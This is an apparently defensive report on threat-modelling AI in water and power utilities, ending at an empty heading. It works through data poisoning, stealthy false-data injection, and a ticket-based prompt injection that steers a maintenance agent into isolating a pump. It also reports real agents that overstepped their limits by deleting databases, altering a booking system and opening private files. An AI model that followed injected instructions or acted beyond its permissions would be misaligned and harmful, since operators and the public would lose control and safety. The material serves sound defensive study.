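A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. A digital signature also shows who approved the file. The NSA recommends using both, along with a provenance record. This is a signed log of where the data came from and every later change, which people can add to but not delete from. If the training database fails its certificate check, the operator should abort the training and audit the data.

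These measures work well against someone who edits the historian or swaps an export file. They protect readings only after signing, so the operator should sign them as close to the sensor as the equipment allows. They don't protect against the tank attack, where the sensor reported a false level and every later system preserved it. Similarly, NSA notes that content credentials, a kind of signed label for files, can't show by themselves that the content is true.

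Held-out reference data is a set of trusted readings that nobody uses for training and few people can change. The operator tests each retrained model on this data before putting the model into service. For the tank, the set might include a midnight reading of 75%, which the original detector flagged. If the retrained detector accepts it, something has gone wrong, even if nobody yet suspects the sensor. In the SWaT tests, a clean test set made the collapse at 1% contamination obvious. But few utilities have recordings of attacks on their own plant, so engineers would have to simulate some. A backdoored model would also pass any test that lacks its trigger.

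Requiring approval before retraining gives someone the chance to review these results. Approval adds little if the approver sees only how well the new model fits recent data, because a poisoned model fits poisoned data well. The approver needs to see how the old and new models compare on the reference set, and how far each important baseline has moved since its last independent check. Holding new readings back for a few weeks before training also gives staff time to discover a fault or an intrusion, although the model will adapt later to legitimate changes.

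Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model, its data or an agent's memory. It depends on knowing when the poisoning began. If the utility discovers the tank attack after 20 nights and restores the detector from a week earlier, the baseline returns to 66.5%, still 6.5 points too high. If the sensor is still sending false readings, the detector will start learning from them again. The provenance record helps because it shows which models learned from that sensor and when they started.

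To detect data that were false when first measured, the operator needs a measurement that the attacker doesn't control. The attacker may also control a second level sensor beside the first because, as Kravchik and colleagues point out, related sensors often share a location, the same protection and a supply chain. Flow meters elsewhere are better. If each percentage point of the tank holds 10 cubic metres, a reported level that is 15 points too high implies 150 cubic metres of water that no meter recorded going in. The most independent check is for a person to visit the tank and measure the depth by hand. If someone did this every week, the attacker could move the baseline by at most 3.5 points between visits.

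## How can a recommendation be manipulated, and will the operator notice?

An attacker can poison a model to change what it learns, or leave the model unchanged and manipulate a single recommendation while the system runs, for example by falsifying a tank level reading. CISA and its co-authors want a person involved in critical decisions, so an operator's approval may be the last check before a bad recommendation affects a pump.

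### Four places to steer the advice

At the hill-town tank, the AI adviser recommends when to run the pump, and the operator accepts or rejects each recommendation. An attacker who wants the tank to run dry could interfere at four points.

| Where | What the attacker changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Live inputs | The tank level, the weather forecast or the electricity price | The adviser works normally on false data and recommends leaving the pump off |
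| Model output | The recommendation on its way to the operator | "Run from midnight" becomes "leave off" |
| Screen | The readings that the operator sees | The tank looks full, so the bad advice looks sensible |
| Alerts | Their timing or number | The one alert that matters arrives late or among forty false ones |

An evasion attack changes a trained model's live inputs so that it gives a wrong answer. If an attacker instead alters the recommendation after the model produces it, the model's own log still holds the original, and an investigator can compare the two. After an evasion attack, the two will match because the model itself produced the bad recommendation.

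The 2026 attacks on US controllers included false data on operators' screens. If the adviser reads the same false values, the operator loses the easiest way to check its advice.

CISA warns that false alarms from AI distract operators, add to their mental workload and can lead to further mistakes. An attacker could exploit this by triggering false alarms just before the midnight pump run, without falsifying any advice.

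### False readings that agree with each other

A grid control centre can't measure everything directly, so it calculates the condition of the grid from many meter readings, which engineers call state estimation. Operators have long checked whether these readings are consistent with each other. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker could change the estimate while still passing this check. The attack works on grids with no AI, but a model that takes the altered estimate as an input will also be wrong.

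The simplified version of state estimation uses one equation:

z = Hx + e

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* the list of unknown quantities and *e* the list of meter errors. *H* is a table showing how each reading depends on the unknowns, based on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The control centre finds the estimate, *x̂*, that best fits the readings. It then works out what the meters should have shown, *Hx̂*, and subtracts this from what they did show. If the difference, called the residual, is larger than a threshold, at least one reading is probably bad.

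Suppose the attacker adds a list of false amounts, *a*, to the readings. If *a* = *Hc*, where *c* is any error the attacker chooses, the estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This equals the old residual, so readings that passed the check before will still pass. The false amounts are exactly the changes the meters would have shown if the grid had changed by *c*.

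Two equally accurate meters on one pipe are enough to show the effect. Both read 10, and the estimate is their average.

| Meter readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 |
| 12 and 10 (attacker adds 2 to one) | 11 | +1 and −1 |
| 12 and 12 (attacker adds 2 to both) | 12 | 0 and 0 |

Changing one meter produces a smaller error and a visible discrepancy. Changing both produces the full error and no discrepancy.

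Suppose an engineer adds a third meter that the attacker can't reach, and it still reads 10. The estimate becomes 11.3, with residuals of 0.7, 0.7 and −1.3. The discrepancy is visible again, but the correct reading has the largest residual. Some methods remove the reading with the largest residual, which here would leave only the two false readings and an estimate of 12. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer journal version under the same title, note that related bad readings can make a good one look the most suspicious. The check therefore needs a measurement that the attacker can't reach, and staff have to know which one it is so that they don't reject it when the others disagree.

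Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker with access to more than *m* − *n* meters can always find an undetectable change, where *m* is the number of meters and *n* the number of unknowns. If all the meters measure a single pressure, that means every meter. In a large grid it can take far fewer, because each meter reflects only a small part of the network. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, the attacker usually needed only 10 to introduce a chosen error into one chosen quantity.

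The attack is difficult to carry out. The attacker has to know *H*, which normally only the control centre holds and which changes whenever staff take equipment out of service. Many of the meters are in protected substations. The equation is also an approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids. Liu and colleagues add, without having tested it, that experienced operators may notice something odd. An AI project that copies the grid model to a supplier's cloud can make *H* easier to obtain.

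Water plants are open to a similar attack. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulates an attacker who sits between the controller and a fluoride-dosing process. The attacker alters the outgoing commands to change the dose and the returning sensor signals to hide the change. CUSUM, a traditional detector that adds up small deviations over time, needed careful tuning and did less well against gradual attacks than another method, PASAD. The paper also surveys real incidents at water plants and concludes that manual intervention has so far prevented contamination.

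### How far small changes can push a model

After a blackout, a power company reconnects customers in stages and needs to know how much electricity each stage will draw. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulated an attack on the AI forecasts behind such a plan. The forecasting model used the previous 72 hours of data. The attacker altered only a few of the weather values, which often come from outside services that the power company can't verify. The table shows the smallest number of altered values that made the plan fail in each of four small networks.

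| Network | Altered weather values | Load left without power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure found | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% |

In one attack that the researchers examined closely, the plan reconnected everything in the same order as it would have without the attack, so an operator reviewing the sequence would have seen nothing unusual. The plan failed because the true load was slightly higher than the forecast. In network 4, the load was 2,844 kilowatts against a forecast of 2,822, a gap of less than 1%. An ordinary forecasting error could easily be that large, so the plan may have had too little spare capacity even without an attacker. Chao and colleagues recommend keeping more generating capacity in reserve, which would help in either case.

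In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) found less damage in simulated factories that save money by moving production to hours when electricity is cheap. They trained a neural network to forecast German electricity prices, then altered its inputs so that expensive hours would look cheap. When the changes were small enough to be hard to notice, the factories kept about 90% of their savings.

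The scheduling software in that study had to respect the limits of the production process whatever the forecast, so the attack cost money but could not produce a schedule that broke those limits. The hill-town adviser also looks for hours when electricity is cheap. A false price forecast could leave the tank empty unless separate software enforced a minimum level, in which case it might only raise the electricity bill. The 90% figure may be optimistic for the defender because Kortmann and Cramer, although they gave their attacker full knowledge of the forecasting model, did not design the false data around the scheduling step. They found that the direction of the changes mattered as well as the size, so a better-designed attack might cost more.

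An attacker may manipulate maintenance advice to prevent needed work from being done. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses jet engine data to test a model that predicts how many more cycles an engine can run. A language model uses the prediction to decide how urgent maintenance is. Slightly altered sensor readings can make a healthy engine look worn out or a failing one look healthy.

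The researchers' defence is a separate program that compares each prediction with earlier ones for the same engine. Remaining life can't increase without a repair, and it can fall by at most one cycle for each cycle run. If the last prediction was 40 cycles, for instance, a new prediction of 60 must be wrong. A simple range check would accept it because 60 is a normal value for an engine. With the comparison in place, a hidden attacker could misrepresent a healthy engine in about one in twenty cases, down from about half. The comparison also stopped every attempt in the tests to hide a failing engine.

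The defence depends on accurate past readings, so it would probably be weaker against an attacker who had falsified them from the start. Arunkumar and colleagues also report that it misses injected text that leaves the urgency unchanged but corrupts another part of the work order. For example, an attacker could have the right job done on the wrong pump.

All these results come from simulations or recorded data, and none of the experiments included a person who could refuse the advice.

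### Do people notice bad advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error, according to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as leaving the pump off when the tank is low. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on nuclear safety reviews, describes how reviewers can take a system's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong, even if the system could not have detected the problem. An attacker who suppresses an alert relies on the operator making the same mistake.

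Recent control-room research offers little direct evidence on false advice. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a simulated formaldehyde plant with four kinds of operator support, and examined whether records of operators' behaviour could predict correct responses to alarms, not whether operators would catch a deceptive recommendation. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), people supervised several drones with a software adviser. On average they took 6.75 actions of the kinds it could suggest, and 4.25 of these followed its advice. They also preferred to deal with alerts shown by the adviser over alerts shown elsewhere. Whoever controls such a display may therefore influence which problems get attention, but the experiment does not give a rate for accepting wrong advice.

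The clearest numbers come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
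|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares good advice with bad advice, so it does not show how well they would have done without advice. But the opening run of correct suggestions resembles what an attacker would find at a plant, where the system's advice may have been correct every night for a year.

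Other studies found much smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images and then received AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave an identification task to cadets at the US Military Academy and to members of the public. Participants switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases in one group and 9.0% in the other. In both groups, the rate of algorithm aversion (rejecting correct AI advice) was about 45%.

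In both experiments, participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. That may explain part of the difference from the mammogram results, although the tasks and people also differed. *Trusting the Tool* cites separate research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance.

Experience with the task also seems to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Evidence was much weaker when experts did work resembling their real jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Plant operators are experts with a stake in the result, so they may be less prone to this bias than the laboratory figures suggest. However, Stein argues that experts who work with highly accurate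 systems check less for themselves and become less likely to detect the system's failures.

A threat model should not use any of these percentages as the chance that an operator accepts false advice. Researchers selected the errors in these studies, the tasks were very different from pump scheduling, and the participants' screens showed true information. An attacker can choose the most believable error and falsify the evidence around it.

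### Workload, lost skill and convincing explanations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. At the pumping station, an operator might be able to accept a recommendation with one click but have to work out a new schedule to refuse it. The evidence on time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, notes that earlier experiments had conflicting results and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

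Operators can also lose the skills they need to judge the advice. CISA and its co-authors warn that people who rely on AI may forget how to run equipment without it, but they don't measure how quickly this happens. An operator who has not planned a night's pumping for two years may no longer find it strange when the adviser recommends keeping the pump off before a hot day.

An explanation can raise trust in a recommendation without helping anyone spot an error. If the tank reading is false, the adviser can still give a clear, logical reason for leaving the pump off. *Trusting the Tool* cites one study in which explanations increased over-reliance and another in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and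 12 nurses. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60%, but the most misleading ones worsened it by more than 100%, even when the accompanying data contradicted the prediction.

Showing the AI's confidence may not help either. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants managed uncrewed vehicles with automated advice. More transparent automation helped them use the advice correctly, but displaying its confidence did not improve accuracy, decision time or workload. For the pump adviser, "leave the pump off, 96% confident" gives the operator nothing to check. A more useful display would show the tank level, the flow in and out, and when the tank would run dry, with the source of each number.

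A utility also shouldn't simply teach its staff to distrust the adviser. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that users with high trust followed more wrong advice, while users with low trust rejected more good advice. An attacker could exploit low trust too, by making the adviser look unreliable for a few weeks so that staff ignore a later warning that matters.

### Most alarms will be false

A utility might add a monitor that flags suspicious recommendations for review. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of manipulated recommendations and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Suppose also that an attacker has manipulated 10 out of 10,000 recommendations.

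| | Manipulated | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 9,990 |
| Flagged | 9.5 | about 200 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | about 9,790 |

The monitor catches 95% of the attacks, but only about one alarm in 22 is real. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate on honest recommendations produces far more false alarms than real ones, which is known as the base-rate problem. A small utility may see no such attack in most years, and in those years every alarm is false, so an operator could reasonably learn to dismiss them.

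The number of alarms per day matters as well as the share that are real. If the adviser makes one recommendation an hour, 10,000 recommendations take nearly 14 months, and the operator gets an alarm about every two days, which is manageable. At one recommendation a minute, the same monitor would raise about 30 alarms a day.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If staff compared each flagged recommendation with a reading from a separate flow meter, and this check had the same error rates, about 9 of the 9.5 real alarms would remain, but only 4 of the 200 false ones. A second AI model that reads the same historian would not give this benefit.

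Arunkumar and colleagues let the operator set in advance a limit on the average share of honest cases the monitor sends to a person, because nuisance alarms give operators a reason to switch monitoring off. With the limit at 5%, the monitor sent fewer than 3% of honest cases. The researchers also point out that an attacker can trigger these referrals on purpose. This can use up the reviewer's time even if the attack doesn't change a decision.

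### When approval is a real control

The operator first needs a measurement that does not come through the same path as the recommendation, such as the flow meter readings or the hand measurement that would reveal a falsified tank level. A second screen that takes its numbers from the same supervisory software is not enough.

The operator also needs time to check the recommendation. If the tank takes four hours to refill before the 6 a.m. peak, the pump has to start by 2 a.m. A recommendation that arrives at 11 p.m. leaves three hours for a check, but one that arrives at 1:50 a.m. leaves ten minutes. An attacker can shorten this time by delaying the message. The utility could therefore set a cut-off after which the operator ignores new advice and follows the standard night schedule.

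Refusing a recommendation has to be as acceptable as approving it. Operators who must justify every refusal to a manager, but never an approval, have a reason to approve. The software should also not treat a lack of response as approval. *LLMs in Network Operations*, a practitioner's account of an AI system for computer networks, reports that only 65 of 4,485 feedback records (1.4%) were human corrections. The system had closed the rest automatically. This is one person's account of one system. The author interprets the figure as a sign of trust, but it could equally mean that nobody checked the system's output. A utility can find out whether its own operators are checking by counting how many approvals involved someone opening the underlying data.

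Operators also need practice running the pump without the adviser, because they can't refuse its advice if they depend on it. Planning one night a week by hand would maintain the skill and give staff a recent example of a sensible schedule. When a recommendation could empty the tank, operators could also write down their own plan before opening the adviser's. This extra work is hard to justify for routine advice.

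The paper on the nursing experiment argues that organisations should evaluate people and algorithms together, including when the algorithm performs badly. A utility can do this in training by inserting false recommendations into a simulated shift and counting how many the operators approve. A handful of trials won't give a precise rate, but if operators approve eight out of ten, the utility should treat those attack paths as open in its threat model and look for a control that doesn't depend on the operator noticing.

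## What changes when the AI can act on its own?

Bad advice from the pump adviser has no effect on the plant until someone acts on it, whereas an agent can carry out its own bad decision within seconds. The waterworks' maintenance agent, for example, reads fault tickets, consults manuals, opens work orders and sends setpoint requests to the supervisory software. The setpoint requests are the obvious danger, but work orders also change the plant, because fitters carry them out.

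### How an agent works

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the runtime, turns some of that text into actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in a popular family of general-purpose agents.

An event, such as a new ticket, starts the cycle. The runtime builds a list of messages containing the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of its tools, any relevant memories and the event. The model processes the list and returns a reply, which may include a request to use a tool. If it does, the runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps.

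Nobody writes the sequence of actions in advance. The same ticket can lead to different actions on different days, because the model's output is partly random and depends on everything else in the list. Passing a test on a hundred tickets is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a conventional program.

### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

The model receives its standing instructions and the ticket as one stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing an instruction in text that should only be data.

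In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types a database command into, say, a web form. Programmers can prevent it by marking part of a query as data, which the database then never executes. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, without separating instructions from data, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

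Developers can make prompt injection harder by marking outside text as data or by training models to prioritise the developer's instructions. Filters that block known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", are weaker because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop the attack.

### From a maintenance ticket to a pump

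Contractors at the waterworks report faults through a web form. An attacker who has stolen one contractor's password files a ticket about a noisy bearing on pump 1. The attacker adds that the standby pump must be isolated tonight and the outlet pressure lowered until the work is finished.

| Step | What joins the message list | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions to read new tickets and arrange the work | The utility |
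| 2 | The ticket, including the extra sentence | The attacker |
| 3 | A request to open a work order isolating the standby pump | The model |
| 4 | Confirmation that the work order exists | The maintenance system |
| 5 | A request to lower the pressure setpoint from 4.0 to 3.2 bar | The model |
| 6 | Confirmation that the request has gone out | The supervisory software |

A hard limit may block the setpoint request, or an operator may have to approve it. The work order may go through without review, since a utility may not ask operators to approve routine jobs. A fitter isolates the standby pump that evening, and if pump 1 then trips, the town loses pressure. Removing the agent's connection to the supervisory software would have stopped the setpoint request but not the work order.

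Genuine tickets also contain requests that the agent is supposed to act on, so a filter that looked for commands would flag nearly every ticket. This ticket differs from a genuine one because its author had no authority to take the standby pump out of service, and the model can't tell that from the wording.

### How often does injection work?

Ferrag and colleagues list attack success rates from several studies. Zhan and colleagues (2025) achieved at least 50% with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the injected text to get past the agent's defences. Chen and colleagues (2025) reached 93% by planting misleading content in the environment of agents that operate mobile phones. The list omits the models, the tools and the number of tries allowed, and developers have released new models since, so neither figure is a usable estimate for a maintenance agent in a plant.

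A low success rate per attempt can also make an agent look safer than it is. If 1% of injected tickets worked and each attempt were independent, an attacker who filed 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A real attacker could do better by learning from each failure. But someone may notice 100 odd tickets, and David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because they can reveal an attacker who is still refining the injected text.

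He suggests treating the impact of an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This is a better basis for a threat model than any published success rate, because the team can work it out from the agent's permissions and it does not change when the supplier announces a more resistant model.

### The confused deputy

In the ticket attack, the agent's account had permission to open work orders, but the contractor's account did not. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

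The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes a fictional organisation that lets an AI purchasing agent use its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

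CISA recommends giving the agent its own identity in the logs. An investigator could then see that the agent opened the work order, but not whose text prompted it to do so. For that, the investigator also needs a record of what the agent had read before it opened the order.

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a contractor's ticket could then do only what the contractor could do. This would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from arranging work, which is its purpose.

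One compromise is to split the job. A model with no permissions reads the ticket and fills in a form with a pump number and a fault code from a fixed list. A separate program that doesn't receive the ticket's text decides what work to order. An attacker can still report a false fault but can no longer add an instruction about the standby pump.

### Agents that rely on each other

The waterworks' maintenance agent might misread a ticket and record pump 2 as broken. A scheduling agent then plans the night without pump 2, and a purchasing agent orders a replacement. When the maintenance agent later finds it, the order may seem like evidence that the pump is broken. The three records appear to confirm one another, but all come from the same mistake.

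The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar cascade, in which one agent invents an answer after a partial failure and later agents accept it as true. An attacker can exploit this trust, since taking over one agent may be enough to mislead the rest.

The agencies suggest having several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and adding a person for high-stakes ones. Several agents that all read the same ticket are a weak check, but an agent that checked pump 2's running hours and motor current would add evidence.

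### When nobody is attacking

Agents have also taken unauthorised actions without an attacker. Three cases from 2026 show different versions of the problem, though none involved operational technology.

In May, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task. It responded by deleting a production database and its backups. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, PocketOS's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

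GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian AI assistant whose user asked it to book gym classes. It reserved them outside the permitted period by altering the gym's booking system, which the user had not approved. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this.

In the third case, one of OpenAI's own agents opened non-public files on a Medicare portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga. The piece counts about 30 incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October. All of them happened during training or evaluation, and about half affected an outside party. Agents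 under test may have fewer safeguards than the ones a utility can buy, so the count is poor evidence of how often a commercial agent would cause such an incident.

A plant agent could fail in a similar way. If its goal is to reduce the number of open alarms, it might raise the alarm limits. If its goal is to keep the pumps available, it might postpone maintenance that requires a shutdown.

The threat model should therefore list the agent as a possible source of harm alongside the state groups, criminals and insiders. It has no motive to assess, so the team should start by asking which of the unacceptable events its accounts would let it cause. Screening tickets for injected text does not prevent harm the agent causes when no text has been injected. Restricting its permissions helps whether or not there was an injection.

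### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. CISA particularly has in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices are therefore less directly aimed at a utility that buys a finished maintenance agent.

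The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies' examples include unauthorised use of physical actuators. Actions caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor do not count, because they treat these as instructed by an adversary.

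By this definition, isolating the standby pump is a control incident if the agent decided to do it on its own, but not if it was following an instruction in the ticket. The distinction is useful for finding the cause afterwards, but the night shift can't be expected to know which case they are dealing with, so the waterworks needs one emergency procedure for both.

Shutting down the server where the agent runs may not be enough to stop it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, which found that an agent connected to several services may continue to act after staff isolate a single machine. At the waterworks, staff would also have to revoke the agent's logins to the maintenance system and the supervisory software, and cancel any work orders it had already opened. Under the October practices, operators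 should also check that monitoring, shutdown and permission limits work before restarting an agent.

### Agents that read and playbooks that write

An operator can also design the system so that the agent never makes important changes itself. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, by Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft (July 2026), describes such a system, which manages a large cloud provider's computer network. The paper treats this network as critical infrastructure, though the network has no pumps or breakers.

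They distinguish four kinds of actor.

| Actor | Right to make changes | Reason to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Full, with extra steps for risky changes | Login and training |
| AI agent | None by default | Authority borrowed from a person |
| Conventional service | Limited | Programmers have reviewed its code |
| Playbook | Limited | People have written, reviewed and tested its steps |

A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps. An agent that finds a problem can request a suitable playbook, which makes the change. At the waterworks, a playbook for switching pumps might check that the standby pump is available, start it, wait for the pressure to settle and then stop the other pump. The agent could request the switch but could not skip the availability check.

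Every request from an agent passes through five layers of permission, and any layer can refuse it. The table adapts them to the waterworks.

| Layer | Question | Example rule |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Can this agent use the system at all? | It must belong to an approved group |
| Tool | Which programs can it use? | The historian, but not the controllers' programming software |
| Function | What can it do there? | Read values, but not change them |
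| Parameter | With which values? | Only pumps 1 to 3 |
| Context | In what circumstances? | Only while a fault is open |

The agent also carries the identity of the person it is working for. It can do only what that person, its own role and the current circumstances all allow. This limit stops a junior employee from using the agent to gain a manager's rights. The limit is less effective against the false ticket, because if a manager told the agent to clear the ticket queue, the agent has the manager's authority while it reads the attacker's text.

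Malik and colleagues report eight months of use with more than 20 agents and 60 playbooks. They recorded no unauthorised changes, and the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. It refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, and permission checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average. They also found that agents regularly hallucinated capabilities and tried to use tools outside their permitted set.

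These results come from the system's own developers, who had no comparison group. Even if the 47 failed attempts were a fair sample of future ones, they would not rule out a 6% success rate, because at that rate all 47 would still fail about one time in twenty. The count also leaves out attempts that nobody detected. The scale is unclear too, since the abstract mentions thousands of operations a day and a later table gives 450.

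A system with no unauthorised changes can still have harmful ones, because a misled agent can start an approved playbook at the wrong moment. Switching pumps is safe on a quiet night but may not be just before the morning peak, so the playbook itself needs to check the state of the plant.

A utility copying the design should check what "read-only" covers. The detailed access rules bar agents from changing network devices and core systems, but can let them change measurement data and ordinary office tools. In a plant, the equivalents would be the historian and the maintenance system. An agent with those rights could corrupt the data that other models learn from, or open a work order to isolate the standby pump.

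Malik and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their design. The person behind a request must be logged in, which is awkward when a fault occurs at night. The parameter rules match text patterns, so they can reject a forbidden pump number but can't express "not while the standby pump is out of service". The design does not fully handle agents that pass work to each other. It also relies on each tool's team to know enough about security to write good rules.

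### Treating the model as untrusted

On an ordinary computer, a program that needs to write to the disk must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks the program's permissions and then acts or refuses. Pirch and colleagues propose treating agents the same way. The runtime acts as the kernel, treating the model as an untrusted user and every tool call as a request it may refuse.

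Malik and colleagues make the same main point, that the check must happen outside the model. Safety rules in the agent's instructions are only text, so later text in the message list can override them.

Playbooks restrict the agent further. A kernel-style check evaluates each request separately, so it could let an agent isolate the standby pump at nine and stop pump 1 at ten if both actions are permitted. A reviewer would not approve a playbook containing both steps, but an agent could produce the same result by starting two approved playbooks in turn, unless the second checks whether the standby pump is available.

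Pirch and colleagues examined four general-purpose agents, including one designed for security and one that runs inside a protective wrapper. Several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents mixed trusted and untrusted text in the same message list. They also enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who compromised that code could undermine the permissions. These agents are far more open than a plant agent should be, since users can extend them with add-ons from strangers, but the results are still a reason to ask a supplier where its permission checks run.

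Buyers should also ask what a supplier means by a playbook. Many agents use "skills", which are written descriptions of how to do a task. The model reads the description and chooses the actions itself, so a skill does not guarantee any particular sequence. A playbook guarantees the sequence only if ordinary software carries out the steps.

### Which jobs to give an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. They want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. They also recommend checking permissions at every request, since an access decision made when the agent started may be out of date. For plants, they refer readers to CISA's guidance on AI in operational technology.

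The agencies do not say which plant tasks are low-risk, and a task's name is a poor guide. Summarising tickets is probably low-risk, while changing a pressure setpoint is not. Work orders can be either. Replacing a lamp is harmless, but isolating a standby pump leaves the town without a backup if another pump fails. The waterworks could let the agent open harmless work orders but only draft risky ones. The maintenance system would enforce this by checking which equipment each order takes out of service.

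For some tasks, the agencies suggest considering alternatives to an agent, including dropping the task. If most tickets concern the same dozen faults, a form with a dozen choices and a fixed rule for each may be enough. The form would also have no free text where an attacker could hide an instruction.

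## How do vendor updates make a threat model out of date?

The limits a utility sets for an agent or other AI product are reliable only while the product stays the same. Vendor feature creep occurs when a supplier gradually adds AI functions, connections or permissions that the operator's original approval did not cover. This can happen without an attacker or a break-in at the supplier, which is usually trying to improve the product. However, an addition can give a later attacker a path that nobody at the utility has examined.

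A utility can also end up with an AI workflow it didn't choose. CISA and its co-authors report that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection.

### Five updates to one product

Suppose the hill-town utility approved its pump adviser two years ago. At the time, the adviser ran on a server in the utility's office, received readings that the plant pushed to it, and recommended when to run the pump. An operator typed the times into the supervisory software. The supplier has since made five changes.

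| Change | What is new | Threat it opens |
|---|---|---|
| An update switches on an assistant that answers questions about the pumps | Maintenance notes flow into a language model | Prompt injection through a contractor's note |
| Forecasting moves to the supplier's cloud | The adviser depends on an internet link and the supplier's servers | An attacker can cut off the advice or falsify it from outside the utility |
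| The supplier replaces the hosted model | The advice depends on a model the utility never tested | Different errors, or a backdoor from poisoned training data |
| The supplier trains a shared model on customers' readings | Operating data flow into a model that others use | Outsiders may learn the plant's routine, and another customer's poisoned data may alter the advice |
| The adviser can send schedules to the supervisory software | Permission to write to a plant system | Whoever controls the adviser can keep the pump off without an operator |

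The change of model is probably the easiest to miss, because the utility's screens and software version can stay the same while the advice changes.

After the fifth change, a model in another company's data centre, trained partly on strangers' data, can start and stop the pump, even though nobody at the utility ever decided to put it under the control of an outside AI.

### How good is the evidence?

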